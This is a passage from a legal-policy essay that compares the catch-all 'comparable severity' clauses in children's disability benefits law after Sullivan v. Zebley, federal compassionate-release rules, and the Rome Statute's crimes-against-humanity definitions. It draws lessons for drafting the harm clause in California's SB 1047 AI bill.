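The list was therefore a shortcut for adults with obvious cases. About a quarter of adult claimants qualified at the last two steps.

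The agency judged children's claims only by its list of impairments. The list defined 125 impairments for adults and another 57 for children, each by specific medical findings, and a child had to have every finding to match a listing. The listing for impaired growth, for example, required a sustained fall of more than 25 percentiles in height and a bone age more than two standard deviations below average. A child whose bone age was slightly too high would not match the listing, however short the child was.

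A child could also qualify if an unlisted impairment "equaled" a listed one. The agency applied this apparent catch-all narrowly. Staff compared the child's medical findings with the single most similar listing, and the findings had to be at least as severe on every criterion. A 1983 ruling barred staff from considering how the impairment affected the child's overall functioning. The method resembles the closest-analog test that Justice Alito used for attempted burglary in *James*, and it has the same weakness when a condition has no close analog.

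### Why the Supreme Court thought no list could be enough

Brian Zebley had brain damage from birth, an intellectual disability, delayed development, and problems with his eyes, muscles and bones. The agency denied him benefits because his condition neither matched nor equaled any listing. He became the lead plaintiff in a class action, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the children in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990).

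Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, took the phrase almost literally. A child qualified if the impairment was "as severe as one that would prevent an adult from working". The comparison was one of degree, and the type of impairment did not matter. Blackmun then identified several groups of children who met this standard but could not qualify under the agency's rules:

- Some had conditions that the agency had not listed. There were no specific listings for spina bifida, Down's syndrome, muscular dystrophy, autism or AIDS.
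- Some had a listed condition in a slightly milder form. The agency had written its listings for impairments that would prevent an adult from doing *any* gainful work, although the statute required only an inability to do *substantial* gainful work.
- Some had a condition that affected them unusually badly, perhaps because of pain or the side effects of medication.
- Some had a combination of impairments. If a child's growth problem was slightly too mild for one listing and the child's IQ was slightly too high for another, the child failed both, however disabling the two were together.

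The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that some children the agency had turned down received benefits for the same impairment at 18, when steps four and five became available to them.

Blackmun didn't think the agency could fix the problem by adding more listings and making them less strict, either. Medical conditions and their combinations vary endlessly, they affect people differently, and doctors keep developing new ways to diagnose them, so no "fixed, finite set of medical criteria" could cover every child whose impairment was severe enough. This is a stronger argument for catch-all clauses than any in the arbitration cases, because it applies even to a well-written list.

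A comparison with widows' benefits also helped the children. Congress had set a stricter test for disabled widows and widowers, who had to be unable to do any gainful work. The agency used the same listings-only method for both groups, which in effect erased the difference Congress had put in the law. Judges usually use such arguments to narrow a catch-all clause, but here it supported a broader reading.

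The agency's main defense was that staff had no practical way to assess children except by comparing their medical records with the list, because children have no jobs. Blackmun replied that staff could ask how an impairment affected a child's normal activities, such as walking, dressing, going to school and playing. He thought this was no harder than asking whether an adult could do any job in the national economy. Some of the agency's own listings already required staff to consider such activities.

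### The dissent's case for the list

Justice Byron White, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissented because he thought Congress had not given the clear instruction that the majority found. The law defined neither "comparable" nor "severity". Severity in adults was measured by the effect on work, which is useless for a child, so the agency faced a "task of comparing apples and oranges". White would have accepted any reasonable method, and he thought the agency's list was one because it had chosen conditions that limited a child's development about as much as the conditions on the adult list limited an adult's ability to work.

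White also argued that payments to adults replaced lost wages, while payments to children helped with the extra cost of their health care, so it made sense to assess a child on medical grounds alone. He said that if the list missed a child's condition, the family could go to court. He warned that individual assessments would be expensive in a program with more than 100,000 child claims a year, and that the money would come out of funds meant for disabled children.

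The majority pointed out that relying on individual lawsuits, as had been suggested, would be wasteful, because the agency was turning down whole categories of children for the same reason and each family would have to prove the same error.

White's point about measurement was harder to answer. Blackmun replaced the ability to work with the ability to do what other children of the same age do. The agency then knew what to compare, but not how far behind a child had to be to qualify. Whether an adult can hold a job is at least roughly a yes-or-no question, but a child can be behind by any amount.

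### "Three good, solid moderates"

The agency had to choose that amount itself. It consulted experts in pediatrics, child psychology and education, as well as advocates, including Zebley's lawyers. Its new rules, issued in February 1991, gave children who did not qualify under the list an "individualized functional assessment".

GAO's *Social Security* (1995) describes how this worked. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress.) Staff at state agencies gathered evidence from doctors, parents and teachers, then rated the child in areas such as communication, movement, social skills, personal behavior and concentration. A child generally qualified with a "moderate" limitation in three areas, or with a "marked" limitation in one and a moderate limitation in another. The listings for mental disorders were stricter, generally requiring two marked limitations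 for children over age two.

A marked limitation interfered "seriously" with a child's functioning, while a moderate one caused "considerable" interference. Staff also had to distinguish weak moderate limitations from strong ones. Officials said the guideline about three moderate limitations was based on "three good, solid moderates", and that two strong ones might be enough for some children.

The new rules also loosened the test for equaling a listing. A child could now qualify through "functional equivalence" if an impairment, whatever its medical cause, limited the child as much as a listed one did.

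### Reopened claims and a growing caseload

The Social Security Administration had to offer new decisions to children whose benefits it had denied or ended since 1980. GAO (1994) reports that the agency notified almost 452,600 of them, and about 321,600 asked for a new decision. By March 1994 it had reconsidered about 287,900 of these cases and approved 129,700, or 45 percent. Some of these children may have been approved because the agency also applied new standards for mental disorders, not because the old listings-only rule had wrongly excluded them.

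The approval rate for other claims changed too, rising from 38 percent in the two years before the ruling to 56 percent in the first two years under the new rules. The number of children receiving benefits increased from 265,000 at the end of 1989 to 955,000 in 1996, according to GAO's *Supplemental Security Income* (1998).

Several other changes happened at almost the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the words "comparable severity" in the statute. Congress had ordered the agency in 1984 to update its listings for mental disorders, and the new children's listings would have taken effect even if Zebley had lost. The agency issued them in December 1990, two months before the functional assessment began. They expanded the categories of disorder from 4 to 11, added attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and put more emphasis on how a child functioned.

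Congress had also ordered a permanent outreach program in December 1989, two months before the ruling, to find disabled children who might qualify. Rising child poverty made more families eligible as well. GAO compared average monthly awards from January 1988 to the ruling with those from February 1991 to the end of 1992, and its figures give a rough way to separate the causes:

| Basis of award | Monthly awards before | Monthly awards after | Share of growth |
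|---|---|---|---|
| Functional assessment | 0 | 3,883 | 41% |
| Listings, mental impairment | 1,854 | 5,501 | 38% |
| Listings, physical impairment | 1,691 | 3,664 | 21% |

The first row shows the ruling's clearest effect. But the other two rows include about 700 awards a month for functional equivalence, which also came from the ruling. Adding these raises the ruling's direct share of the growth in awards to about 48 percent.

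The last row suggests how much extra applications mattered. The new mental listings couldn't have helped children with physical impairments, and functional equivalence explains at most 700 of the roughly 2,000 additional awards a month. Most of the rest probably came from outreach, publicity and poverty. Some of the publicity was about the ruling, so it is hard to assign to one cause. The Social Security Administration's *Administering Social Security* reports that the agency worked with 150 national organizations and put up more than 125,000 posters to reach children whose claims the decision might affect.

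So the Court's reading directly accounted for somewhat less than half of the growth in new awards through 1992, and somewhat more if the effect of the publicity is also attributed to it. The effect was still large. From February 1991 to September 1994, about 219,000 children qualified through the functional assessment alone, and their benefits could cost about $1 billion a year.

### Was the standard too subjective?

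GAO concluded in 1995 that the functional assessment had "fundamental flaws" because every step depended on the judgment of state staff. If a child got into fights at school, for instance, staff had to decide whether this showed a limitation in social skills, personal behavior or both. If they counted the fights in both areas, the child could have two moderate limitations instead of one and would then need only one more to qualify.

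At training sessions in June 1994, staff from across the country rated the same children from the same case files. They were split in every case, and the majority sometimes disagreed with the agency's national disability office. Because these staff applied the standard for a living and had the same information, their disagreement is a fairly direct sign that its results were hard to predict.

Two reviews of past decisions also found problems. The agency's national office rechecked 617 claims from children with behavioral and learning disorders. Based on that review, GAO calculated that about 13 percent of the 325 awards among them should have been denials and another 23 percent lacked enough evidence. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed 129 awards based on functional assessments and found that 13 percent were wrong and 29 percent had too little evidence.

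These error rates were probably higher than the rate for the program as a whole. Both reviews concentrated on hard-to-judge mental impairments, and the disorders in the first made up only about 20 percent of children's applications. GAO warned that the first review's results could not be projected to other claims.

The errors also mostly favored awarding benefits. Of the 292 denials in the first review, the national office thought only 4 should have been awards. If staff had been guessing, they would probably have wrongly denied more claims. One possible explanation is pressure from the courts and advocates. In 1991, a federal court ordered extra checks on denials, especially in ten states with low approval rates. The next year, Zebley's lawyers urged legal aid groups to "confront" the directors of some state agencies about their "sub-par performance".

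Another explanation is that staff treated a guideline as a rule. The agency had described a child with three moderate limitations as an example of a disabled child, but some staff approved every child who had three, however weak. When they found two, they sometimes looked for a third. Adding numbers to a vague standard can make it more predictable, but it also gives people a number to aim for.

Approval rates then fell to 32 percent in 1994, lower than before the ruling, although the phrase in the statute had not changed. Later applicants may have had weaker cases, or staff may have become stricter, but GAO's figures don't show which. A family applying in 1994 would have greatly overestimated its chances if it had relied on the 1992 approval rate.

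The most damaging accusation was that parents coached their children to misbehave or fail at school so that the children would qualify. Newspapers wrote about "crazy checks". The evidence of coaching was weak. The agency's review found signs of possible coaching or faking in 13 of the 617 files. Only 3 of those children had received benefits, and the awards did not depend on the suspicious test results. The inspector general found no evidence of coaching. GAO pointed out that a review of files can't rule out coaching, since parents would do it at home.

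GAO suggested that Congress consider ending the functional assessment and having the agency assess every child's functioning under revised listings. A national commission that reported in 1995 could not agree whether to change the definition of disability.

### The 1996 repeal

In August 1996, as part of welfare reform, Congress replaced "comparable severity" with a definition that required an impairment causing "marked and severe functional limitations". Congress also ended the functional assessment and, according to the Social Security Administration's *Supplemental security income*, ordered the agency to remove "maladaptive behavior" from one part of its mental listings. *Regulations on SSI Eligibility for Children* (GAO, 1997) says that Congress had considered GAO's findings about subjectivity.

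The report accompanying the final bill said that where a listing measured areas of functioning, a child should have at least two marked limitations. The agency set its general threshold at two marked limitations or one "extreme" limitation. This excluded many children who had qualified with one marked and one moderate limitation, or with three moderate ones.

The agency had to review about 288,000 children already receiving benefits. The number who lost them depends on when the count was made. According to the opening statement at a 1998 Senate Finance Committee hearing, nearly 148,000 had lost benefits, of whom 22,000 had won them back on appeal. GAO's *Supplemental Security Income* (1999) reports that by November 1998 the agency had found about 115,300 children ineligible on medical grounds, and about half were appealing. The agency expected the final number to be about 100,000, or roughly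 one in ten of the children receiving benefits at the end of 1996.

The new wording did not end the uncertainty. In 1998 GAO reported that 28 of the agency's listings could still let children qualify with less than two marked limitations or one extreme limitation, including some listings for common conditions such as asthma and epilepsy. By that November the agency had taken a second look at about 21,800 children who had lost benefits, and had reversed its decision for about 5,000. (Some of these mistakes were procedural, such as failing to contact a family properly, so they don't all reflect on the definition.)

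The number of children receiving benefits has also kept changing without any major change in the law. It fell to about 847,000 in 2000, rose to 1.3 million in 2013 and fell back to about 1.0 million in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says the reasons are not well understood. This is another reason to be careful about attributing the earlier growth to the words "comparable severity".

Congress dropped the phrase "comparable severity" and raised the threshold, but the program kept a catch-all test. A child can still qualify if an unlisted condition "functionally equals" the listings. Staff still look at how the child learns, moves and gets along with others, among other things.

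### From disability benefits to AI law

California's attorney general could have cited *Zebley* to argue that SB 1047's clause covered harms the bill didn't list. Seven justices read "comparable severity" as a test of degree and refused to let an agency replace it with a closed list. The disability statute also named the general class it covered, physical and mental impairments, much as SB 1047's clause refers to harms to "public safety and security". If the justices could compare autism with a growth disorder, a court could perhaps compare an election disaster with a cyberattack.

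A developer would have had a strong reply to an argument based on *Zebley*. In the Social Security Act, "comparable severity" referred to a general standard, the inability to work, and the agency added a list only later. A broad reading therefore made nothing in the statute redundant, and the justices had no reason to look for a theme among listed items. SB 1047's list was in the bill itself, so the arguments from *ejusdem generis* and surplusage would still have applied. *Zebley* shows that judges can read the phrase as a test of degree, but it gives them little reason to do so despite those arguments.

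Blackmun's argument against relying on a list applies better to AI. AI capabilities change at least as quickly as medical diagnoses, and harms can combine in ways that drafters don't foresee. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital network does $450 million of damage and injures slightly fewer people than a court would call "mass casualties". The attack would just miss both thresholds in SB 1047's cyberattack item, like the child whose growth problem and IQ each just missed a listing. The comparable-severity clause could have let a court consider the two losses together.

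Blackmun's way of comparing unlike impairments is also worth borrowing. He asked what they stopped a child from doing, and a regulator could similarly ask what a harm stops a city or state from doing, such as treating patients, supplying power or holding a valid election. This would put a wrecked election and a long power failure on the same scale, which counting deaths and dollars does not do. But people would disagree about how much disruption was enough, just as the benefits staff disagreed about moderate limitations.

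Those staff also had advantages that nobody would have had under SB 1047. The Social Security Administration could write binding rules, consult experts and train the people who made decisions. It also handled enough claims to check samples for consistency. SB 1047 provided only for non-binding guidance, and harms on the scale it described should be rare, so a court might have seen one case in a decade. If trained staff with written definitions could not agree on borderline claims, judges with no such training or definitions would probably not agree on borderline harms. The comparison is less worrying for clear cases, such as a disaster that kills 3,000 people, because GAO's evidence came mainly from children with less severe behavioral and learning disorders.

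The biggest difference is that an AI developer would have had to predict the meaning of "comparable severity" before releasing a model, while a family applying for benefits had a child who was already impaired and didn't need to know in advance exactly what the law covered. An agency mistake in the child's favor cost the government up to about $5,500 a year, and the agency could review the case later. A developer's wrong prediction could have led to a court order or a large penalty. The opinions in *Zebley* do not discuss vagueness, and a decision about who can receive a benefit is little help in judging whether a law gives fair notice to those it can punish.

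A state that wanted to use the phrase in an AI law could reduce this problem by letting an agency issue binding rules, with examples of harms that do and don't count. The rules would have to allow for unlisted harms, or the agency would repeat the mistake that the Social Security Administration made before 1990. The rules could also protect developers who followed them in good faith from penalties for harms that the agency added later.

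## "Similar in gravity" in the rules for early release from prison

Neither SB 1047 nor the disability statute in *Zebley* defined "comparable severity". The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal Sentencing Guidelines, was clearer about a similar clause it drafted in 2023. The clause lets judges shorten a prison sentence for unlisted reasons that are "similar in gravity" to the listed ones. In its official explanation, the Commission says the unlisted reasons don't have to be similar in any other way.

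Federal judges usually can't change a sentence after imposing it, but since 1984 they have been able to reduce one for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", a power commonly known as compassionate release. Congress didn't define those words but told the U.S. Sentencing Commission to describe what should count, with criteria and "a list of specific examples". It also required every reduction to be consistent with the Commission's policy statements.

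For more than 30 years, a judge could use this power only if the director of the federal Bureau of Prisons asked. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's old list covered illness, age and family circumstances, and ended with any other extraordinary and compelling reason that the director identified. That catch-all clause gave the director no test for deciding what qualified. According to the Commission's *Amendment 814*, the bureau's requests led to relief for about two dozen prisoners a year, and most requests were for people who were dying or profoundly incapacitated.

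In 2018 the First Step Act let prisoners ask judges directly for early release. The Commission had too few members to update its policy statement between early 2019 and 2022, and most appeals courts held that the old one didn't apply to prisoners' own motions. So for about four years, most judges had little guidance beyond the words "extraordinary and compelling". They accepted dozens of reasons, and the Commission reviewed their decisions before it wrote the new text.

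### The list and its catch-all clause

The new policy statement, section 1B1.13 of the Sentencing Guidelines, took effect on November 1, 2023. It has six grounds for reducing a sentence:

- (1) medical circumstances, such as a terminal illness or a dangerous condition that the prison isn't treating;
- (2) age, for prisoners who are at least 65, whose health is seriously deteriorating because of aging, and who have served 10 years or 75 percent of their sentence, whichever is less;
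- (3) family circumstances, such as being the only person available to care for an incapacitated spouse or parent;
- (4) sexual abuse or serious physical abuse in custody, by prison staff or anyone else with control over the prisoner;
- (5) other circumstances "similar in gravity" to those in (1) to (4);
- (6) an unusually long sentence, if the prisoner has served at least 10 years and a change in the law has produced a "gross disparity" with the sentence that a court would probably impose today.

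Clause (5) lets a judge consider several circumstances together. For example, a prisoner might be 63 and in failing health, with a disabled brother whose only other caregiver is frail. The prisoner is too young for the age ground, and the family ground requires that no other caregiver be available. A judge could still decide that the two problems together are as grave as a listed one. Children with several milder impairments needed a rule like this before *Zebley*, and SB 1047's clause didn't include one.

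Clause (5) doesn't explain how to measure gravity. The listed reasons range from terminal cancer to a parent's need for care, and it isn't clear which of them an unlisted reason has to match. The least serious one seems the natural minimum, as it did for SB 1047. But SB 1047's list at least had a figure of $500 million, while a judge applying clause (5) has no number to start from. (This vagueness carries little legal risk. *Beckles* protects the advisory Guidelines from vagueness challenges, and a prisoner who might benefit from an open-ended clause has no reason to attack it.)

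Two other provisions limit the kinds of reasons that count under clause (5). A change in the law can help a prisoner qualify only under ground (6), and rehabilitation is never enough by itself. The Commission gives the example of a prisoner who has an excellent record in custody, committed the crime in his late teens or early twenties, and would receive a somewhat shorter sentence today. The judge has to ignore the change in sentencing when deciding whether the prisoner qualifies. If his record and his age at the time of the crime are enough, the judge can then consider the change when deciding how much to reduce the sentence.

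So the Commission restricted certain types of reason by naming them. This approach is easier to apply than *ejusdem generis*, because a judge doesn't have to work out what terminal illness, old age and abuse by a guard have in common.

### Ruling out similarity in kind

In February 2023, the U.S. Sentencing Commission requested comments on a draft that offered several versions of the catch-all clause (*Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, 2023). The Department of Justice (2023) supported Option 1, which it said would let judges accept new reasons "similar in kind" to the listed ones. NACDL, the main association of criminal defense lawyers, preferred Option 3 (*Proposed Amendments To The Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, And Official Commentary*, 2023).

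The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) wrote in its final explanation that it had "specifically rejected" a requirement that other reasons for release be similar to the listed ones "in nature and consequence", and that they had to be similar "only in gravity". Under the rejected test, a prisoner would probably have needed something like a medical problem or a relative with no one to care for them. Having committed the crime at 18 would have been hard to fit under that test, even if a judge felt strongly about it.

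The Commission gave two reasons. It thought a test of gravity was already implicit in the statute, since a trivial reason can't be extraordinary and compelling. It also thought that judges who knew the facts of a case, and the appeals courts reviewing their decisions, could develop the standard better than an agency trying to predict every good reason for release in advance. The second reason resembles Justice Blackmun's argument against closed lists in *Zebley*.

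This explanation removes the main argument for reading the clause narrowly. In *Begay*, Justice Breyer inferred a requirement of similarity in kind from the list. A judge can't easily do the same here, because the Commission considered that requirement and rejected it.

The policy statement's wording supports the same conclusion. Its family ground covers a person whose relationship with the prisoner is "similar in kind" to that of an immediate family member, so the drafters knew how to require similarity in kind and did so two paragraphs before the catch-all clause. NAAUSA, the association that represents federal prosecutors, disliked even that phrase. Its *Testimony to US Sentencing Commission* calls the phrase "too vague a standard" and warns that prisoners could use it to include almost any close friend. It also objects that prosecutors would have to investigate people's private lives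 to check such claims.

Clause (5) doesn't state that the type of circumstance is irrelevant. The drafters say so only in their explanation, which is a weakness because some judges give little weight to what drafters write outside the text. Adding "whether or not similar in kind" to the clause would have been safer.

### Reasons that judges have accepted

The Commission's explanation cites several decisions from the years when judges had no applicable list. In 2021, a federal judge in Indiana reduced the sentence of a man whose 21-year-old son needed round-the-clock care, finding this "analogous" to having a minor child. Other judges accepted a prisoner's need to care for a sister with dementia, an aunt with advanced cancer or an incapacitated parent. At the time, the Commission's family ground covered only minor children, spouses and registered partners.

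All of these reasons would probably also have passed a test of similarity in kind, since they were about caring for relatives. The Commission then expanded the family ground to cover them. An open-ended standard can therefore improve a list over time, because judges accept reasons that the drafters missed and the drafters add the common ones. This works only with a steady supply of cases, which federal prisons provide.

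Youth at the time of the crime is a better test of relying on gravity alone, because it doesn't resemble illness, old age, family hardship or abuse. Judges gave it as a reason 19 times in the 2025 fiscal year. No listed ground covers it, so they most likely relied on clause (5), although some may have considered it among a prisoner's individual circumstances under ground (6).

### Questions that divided the appeals courts

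Before 2026, the federal appeals courts disagreed about two reasons for early release. One was doubt about the prisoner's guilt. Eight appeals courts refused to consider it, but the First and Ninth Circuits allowed it, so a prisoner sentenced in Boston could raise it while one sentenced in New York could not.

The other was a change in sentencing law that Congress had not applied to existing prisoners. Six appeals courts refused to count it, and four allowed it at least in combination with other facts. The Commission tried to settle this in 2023 with ground (6). But the Third Circuit in 2024, and the Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits in 2025, decided they didn't have to follow the Commission on this point.

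Nobody disputed that spending decades in prison for someone else's crime, or under a penalty that Congress has since abandoned, is serious. The courts disagreed both times about whether this was the right kind of reason for compassionate release.

### How often prisoners succeed, and where

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compassionate Release Data Report* (2026) for fiscal 2025 counts 2,795 decisions, of which 394 were grants. The edition for October 2025 to March 2026, also published in 2026, counts another 894 decisions. Federal fiscal years begin in October, so the new policy statement took effect one month into fiscal 2024.

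| Fiscal year | Motions decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,340 | 642 | 12.0% |
| 2023 | 3,189 | 442 | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 3,047 | 485 | 15.9% |
| 2025 | 2,795 | 394 | 14.1% |
| 2026, first half | 894 | 125 | 14.0% |

The new wording did not cause a surge like the one in children's disability benefits after *Zebley*. This offers limited reassurance, because most judges had already been using an open-ended standard for years, and clause (5) mostly codified that practice.

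Success rates vary enormously between districts. These six were all among the ten busiest in fiscal 2025:

| District | Circuit | Granted, fiscal 2025 | Granted, October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Fourth | 30 of 95 (32%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Eastern Virginia | Fourth | 17 of 135 (13%) | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Eastern North Carolina | Fourth | 6 of 103 (6%) | 0 of 26 |
| Southern Florida | Eleventh | 24 of 187 (13%) | 4 of 37 (11%) |
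| Western Missouri | Eighth | 4 of 114 (4%) | 2 of 43 (5%) |
| Southern Iowa | Eighth | 0 of 81 | 0 of 19 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If each motion in Southern Iowa had the national 14.1 percent chance of success, the probability of 81 denials in a row would be about 1 in 200,000.

The dispute about changes in sentencing law seems to be part of the explanation. In fiscal 2025, judges granted 19.6 percent of motions in the four circuits that had accepted such changes as a reason for early release, and 7.8 percent in the six that had rejected them. Those circuits may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that much of the unpredictability came from disagreement about one kind of reason.

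It can't explain the gap between Maryland and Eastern North Carolina, which are under the same appeals court, or why Eastern Virginia's rate more than doubled within months. The prisoners in these districts may have had different problems, or the judges may have had different ideas about how grave a reason had to be. The Commission's figures can't separate these explanations, because nobody has given the same files to judges in different districts, as the Social Security Administration did with its benefits staff.

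The figures are also a poor measure of clause (5). Even a prisoner with a good enough reason can lose, because the judge must also consider general sentencing factors such as the nature of the crime. Those factors were the most common reason for denial in the latest half-year, at 23 percent of all the reasons judges gave. The lack of an extraordinary and compelling reason came second, at about 13 percent, and about 8 percent concerned prisoners who had not first gone through the Bureau of Prisons properly. A district that is generous about gravity could therefore still have a low success rate if it is strict about dangerous prisoners.

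The Commission doesn't report how many grants relied on clause (5). Its table of reasons has a row for every other ground but none for that one. For the 394 grants in fiscal 2025, judges gave 631 reasons:

- 207 matched grounds (1) to (4);
- 80 matched ground (6);
- 53 were missing from the records;
- 291 had no numbered ground.

The 291 reasons in the last group set a rough upper limit for clause (5) of 46 percent of all reasons, or 55 percent if every missing reason also belonged there. But 95 of them cited rehabilitation, which always accompanied another reason, and about 120 concerned the original sentence and may belong with ground (6). That leaves 74, or about 12 percent, including youth and five cases in which the prisoner "nearly" met a listed requirement. Clause (5) was therefore probably the basis for between a tenth and a half of the reasons, a range too wide to be of much use.

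### Innocence and outdated sentences at the Supreme Court

On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court resolved both of the appeals courts' disagreements, and each time it ruled against the prisoners.

Joe Fernandez was serving life for a murder for hire in which two people died. His cousin had testified against him, and courts had repeatedly rejected his challenges to the conviction. Years later, the trial judge felt "a certain disquiet" about the cousin's testimony and granted Fernandez compassionate release. The Supreme Court held in *Fernandez v. United States* (2026) that doubts about a conviction can't justify compassionate release. Congress has a separate procedure for attacking convictions, with a one-year deadline and usually only one attempt, and prisoners could avoid those limits if they could make the same argument in a request for compassionate release. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing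 for six justices, added that whether a reason is compelling depends on what it is supposed to justify. For example, a 25th wedding anniversary is a good reason to shorten a business trip but not a prison sentence.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, read the statute as setting a test of "degree, not type". She imagined Paul, an innocent man serving a life sentence who finds conclusive evidence of his innocence after his trial. If his trial was otherwise lawful, the usual procedure may not help him. Few reasons for release are graver than innocence, and on gravity alone Paul's case would far outrank that of a prisoner with a sick aunt, but the majority's rule excludes him. Barrett fairly replied that the Court had never decided whether someone like Paul could use the usual procedure, though that leaves him with no assured way to seek release.

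The second case concerned Daniel Rutherford, who committed two armed robberies in 2003 and received more than 42 years in prison. Mandatory penalties for using a gun accounted for 32 of those years. In 2018, Congress reduced the minimum for the same gun charges to 14 years, but not for people who had already been sentenced. In *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), the same six Supreme Court justices held that the difference between the old and new penalties can't count as an extraordinary and compelling reason, either alone or in combination with others, and that ground (6) was invalid to the extent that it allowed this.

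Barrett reasoned that new penalties usually apply only to future cases, so the difference was not extraordinary, and that Congress's deliberate choice could hardly be a compelling reason to undo the result. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that aging, illness and losing relatives are ordinary too, yet everyone agrees that judges can consider them. She thought the statute posed a question "of degree, not of kind". Her reply answers the point about "extraordinary" well, but it is weaker against Barrett's other concern, that judges could use a test based only on gravity to escape any mandatory sentence they thought too harsh.

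Neither decision interpreted clause (5), but both limit it, because the Commission can't allow a reason that the statute excludes. The Court also described medical condition, age and family circumstances as the "heartland" of compassionate release, and called them all personal circumstances. A lower court could treat this as the trait that the listed reasons share, and refuse any reason that wasn't personal to the prisoner. This would bring back a loose version of the test the Commission rejected in 2023.

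The Court expressly left open whether reasons beyond personal circumstances could qualify, and whether judges could consider, for example, that a prisoner's partners in the same crime had received much lighter sentences. Until courts answer these questions, a prisoner with an unusual but impersonal reason can't be confident that clause (5) covers it, even though the clause's drafters clearly wanted gravity to be the only test.

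The Commission's explanation was clear, but an agency's view of which reasons count has to fit the law that gives the agency its power. To avoid part of this problem, a legislature that wants an AI regulator to add harms of any type should say so in the statute rather than leave the regulator to announce it later.

*Fernandez* suggests a further limit that would be harder to avoid through drafting. Suppose a state had both a general clause like SB 1047's and a specific law on election deepfakes, with short deadlines and small penalties. A developer could argue that the attorney general must use the specific law, however much damage a deepfake did, because using the general clause would bypass those limits. The legislature would have to specify which law applies when a harm falls under both.

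## "Comparable gravity" in international criminal law

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression, and can sentence them to life in prison. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the 1998 treaty that created the court, has two catch-all clauses in its definition of crimes against humanity. One uses the phrase "comparable gravity", which means almost the same as SB 1047's "comparable severity". Neither clause sets a numerical threshold, and judges have had to apply both.

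### Two clauses in one article

An act is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and the perpetrator knows about the attack. *Article 7 Crimes against humanity* sets out the acts that qualify, such as murder, torture and persecution. Item 7(1)(g) lists rape, sexual slavery, enforced prostitution, forced pregnancy and enforced sterilization, and adds "any other form of sexual violence of comparable gravity". The final item, 7(1)(k), covers "other inhumane acts of a similar character" that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to a person's body or health.

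The sexual-violence clause specifies the type of harm, so judges compare only its gravity. The inhumane-acts clause leaves the type open but requires an act to resemble the listed crimes in character and to cause one of the results the clause mentions.

A companion document, the Elements of Crimes, lists what a prosecutor has to prove for each crime. The sexual-violence clause requires a sexual act that involves force, coercion or a victim who can't genuinely consent, and that is comparable in gravity to the other offenses in 7(1)(g). According to the Case Matrix Network, the inhumane-acts clause requires an act similar in character to "any other act" in the article's list, and a footnote defines "character" as nature and gravity. The drafters thus explicitly required similarity in both kind and degree, whereas Justice Breyer had to infer the requirement of similarity in kind in *Begay*.

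The phrase "any other act" means that an unlisted act has to match only one of the listed acts, a point SB 1047 left open. The sexual-violence clause is less clear on this point because it refers to the other offenses in the plural.

The introduction to the ICC's Elements of Crimes states that a person need not have personally judged an act to be "inhumane" or "severe". Knowing the facts is normally enough. A commander who sincerely thinks some humiliation is trivial can still be convicted if the court disagrees.

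### The rule against analogy

Article 22 of the treaty seems to conflict with both clauses. It says that nobody is criminally responsible unless their conduct was a crime under the treaty at the time. Judges must interpret the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused. The underlying principle, *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"), protects defendants from unclear laws much as the US vagueness doctrine does.

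Deciding whether one act is "similar" to another closely resembles reasoning by analogy. But states wrote the comparison into the definition, so a judge who makes it seems to be applying the definition, not extending it. Article 22 also requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favor of the accused, so the accused should win if two careful judges could reasonably disagree about whether an act is grave enough. If courts followed this rule, both clauses would cover only acts whose gravity is fairly obvious.

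### Human rights treaties as a guide

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in 1993, worked from an even less detailed text. Its list of crimes against humanity ended with only the words "other inhumane acts". In *Kupreškić* (2000), the tribunal tried six Bosnian Croats over an attack on the Muslim inhabitants of Ahmići, a village in central Bosnia. Prosecutors charged murder, persecution and inhumane acts.

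In ICTY's *The Applicable Law*, the judgment's chapter on legal definitions, the judges acknowledged a concern that this category was too imprecise for criminal law. They still thought it should be left open, because a complete list would create opportunities for evasion. They quoted the Red Cross, which had written that no list could "catch up with the imagination of future torturers". This argument is even stronger than Justice Blackmun's about medical conditions in *Zebley*, because torturers can deliberately look for gaps in a list.

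The judges thought *ejusdem generis* was too general to be a safe guide. A court in Tel Aviv had relied on it in 1951, when it limited the same phrase in an Israeli law on Nazi crimes to acts that resembled the listed ones in nature and gravity. The judges also criticized the ICC's then-new wording because the words "of a similar character" gave no legal standard for identifying the acts.

Instead, the tribunal started from human rights texts, such as the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two UN covenants of 1966. Its method had roughly three steps:

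1. Identify a basic right that these texts protect.
2. Ask whether the act violated that right.
3. Ask whether the violation, carried out systematically and on a large scale, was as serious as the listed crimes.

The judges gave the forcible transfer of civilians, enforced prostitution and enforced disappearance as examples of acts that would qualify. They then returned to *ejusdem generis*, but only for "comparing and assessing the gravity" of an act. American courts mostly use the rule to identify what kind of thing the listed items have in common, whereas the tribunal relied on treaties to identify the kind of act and used the rule to judge how serious it was.

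This method has an advantage over the American one because judges must find a right in a text that many governments have accepted, rather than choose any trait that the listed items share. But human rights law also protects people from censorship and unfair trials, and most violations of those rights are not crimes against humanity. The third step therefore has to exclude many rights violations, and the court gave little guidance on how to apply it.

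The tribunal wasn't consistent about using human rights law, either. Later in the same chapter, it refused to take its definition of persecution from refugee law or human rights law, because convicting someone on that basis would violate the principle of legality. The two positions may be consistent if the tribunal used the treaties only to find candidate inhumane acts, then decided which ones qualified by their seriousness. But then the result depends mostly on the test of seriousness, which is the vague part of the method.

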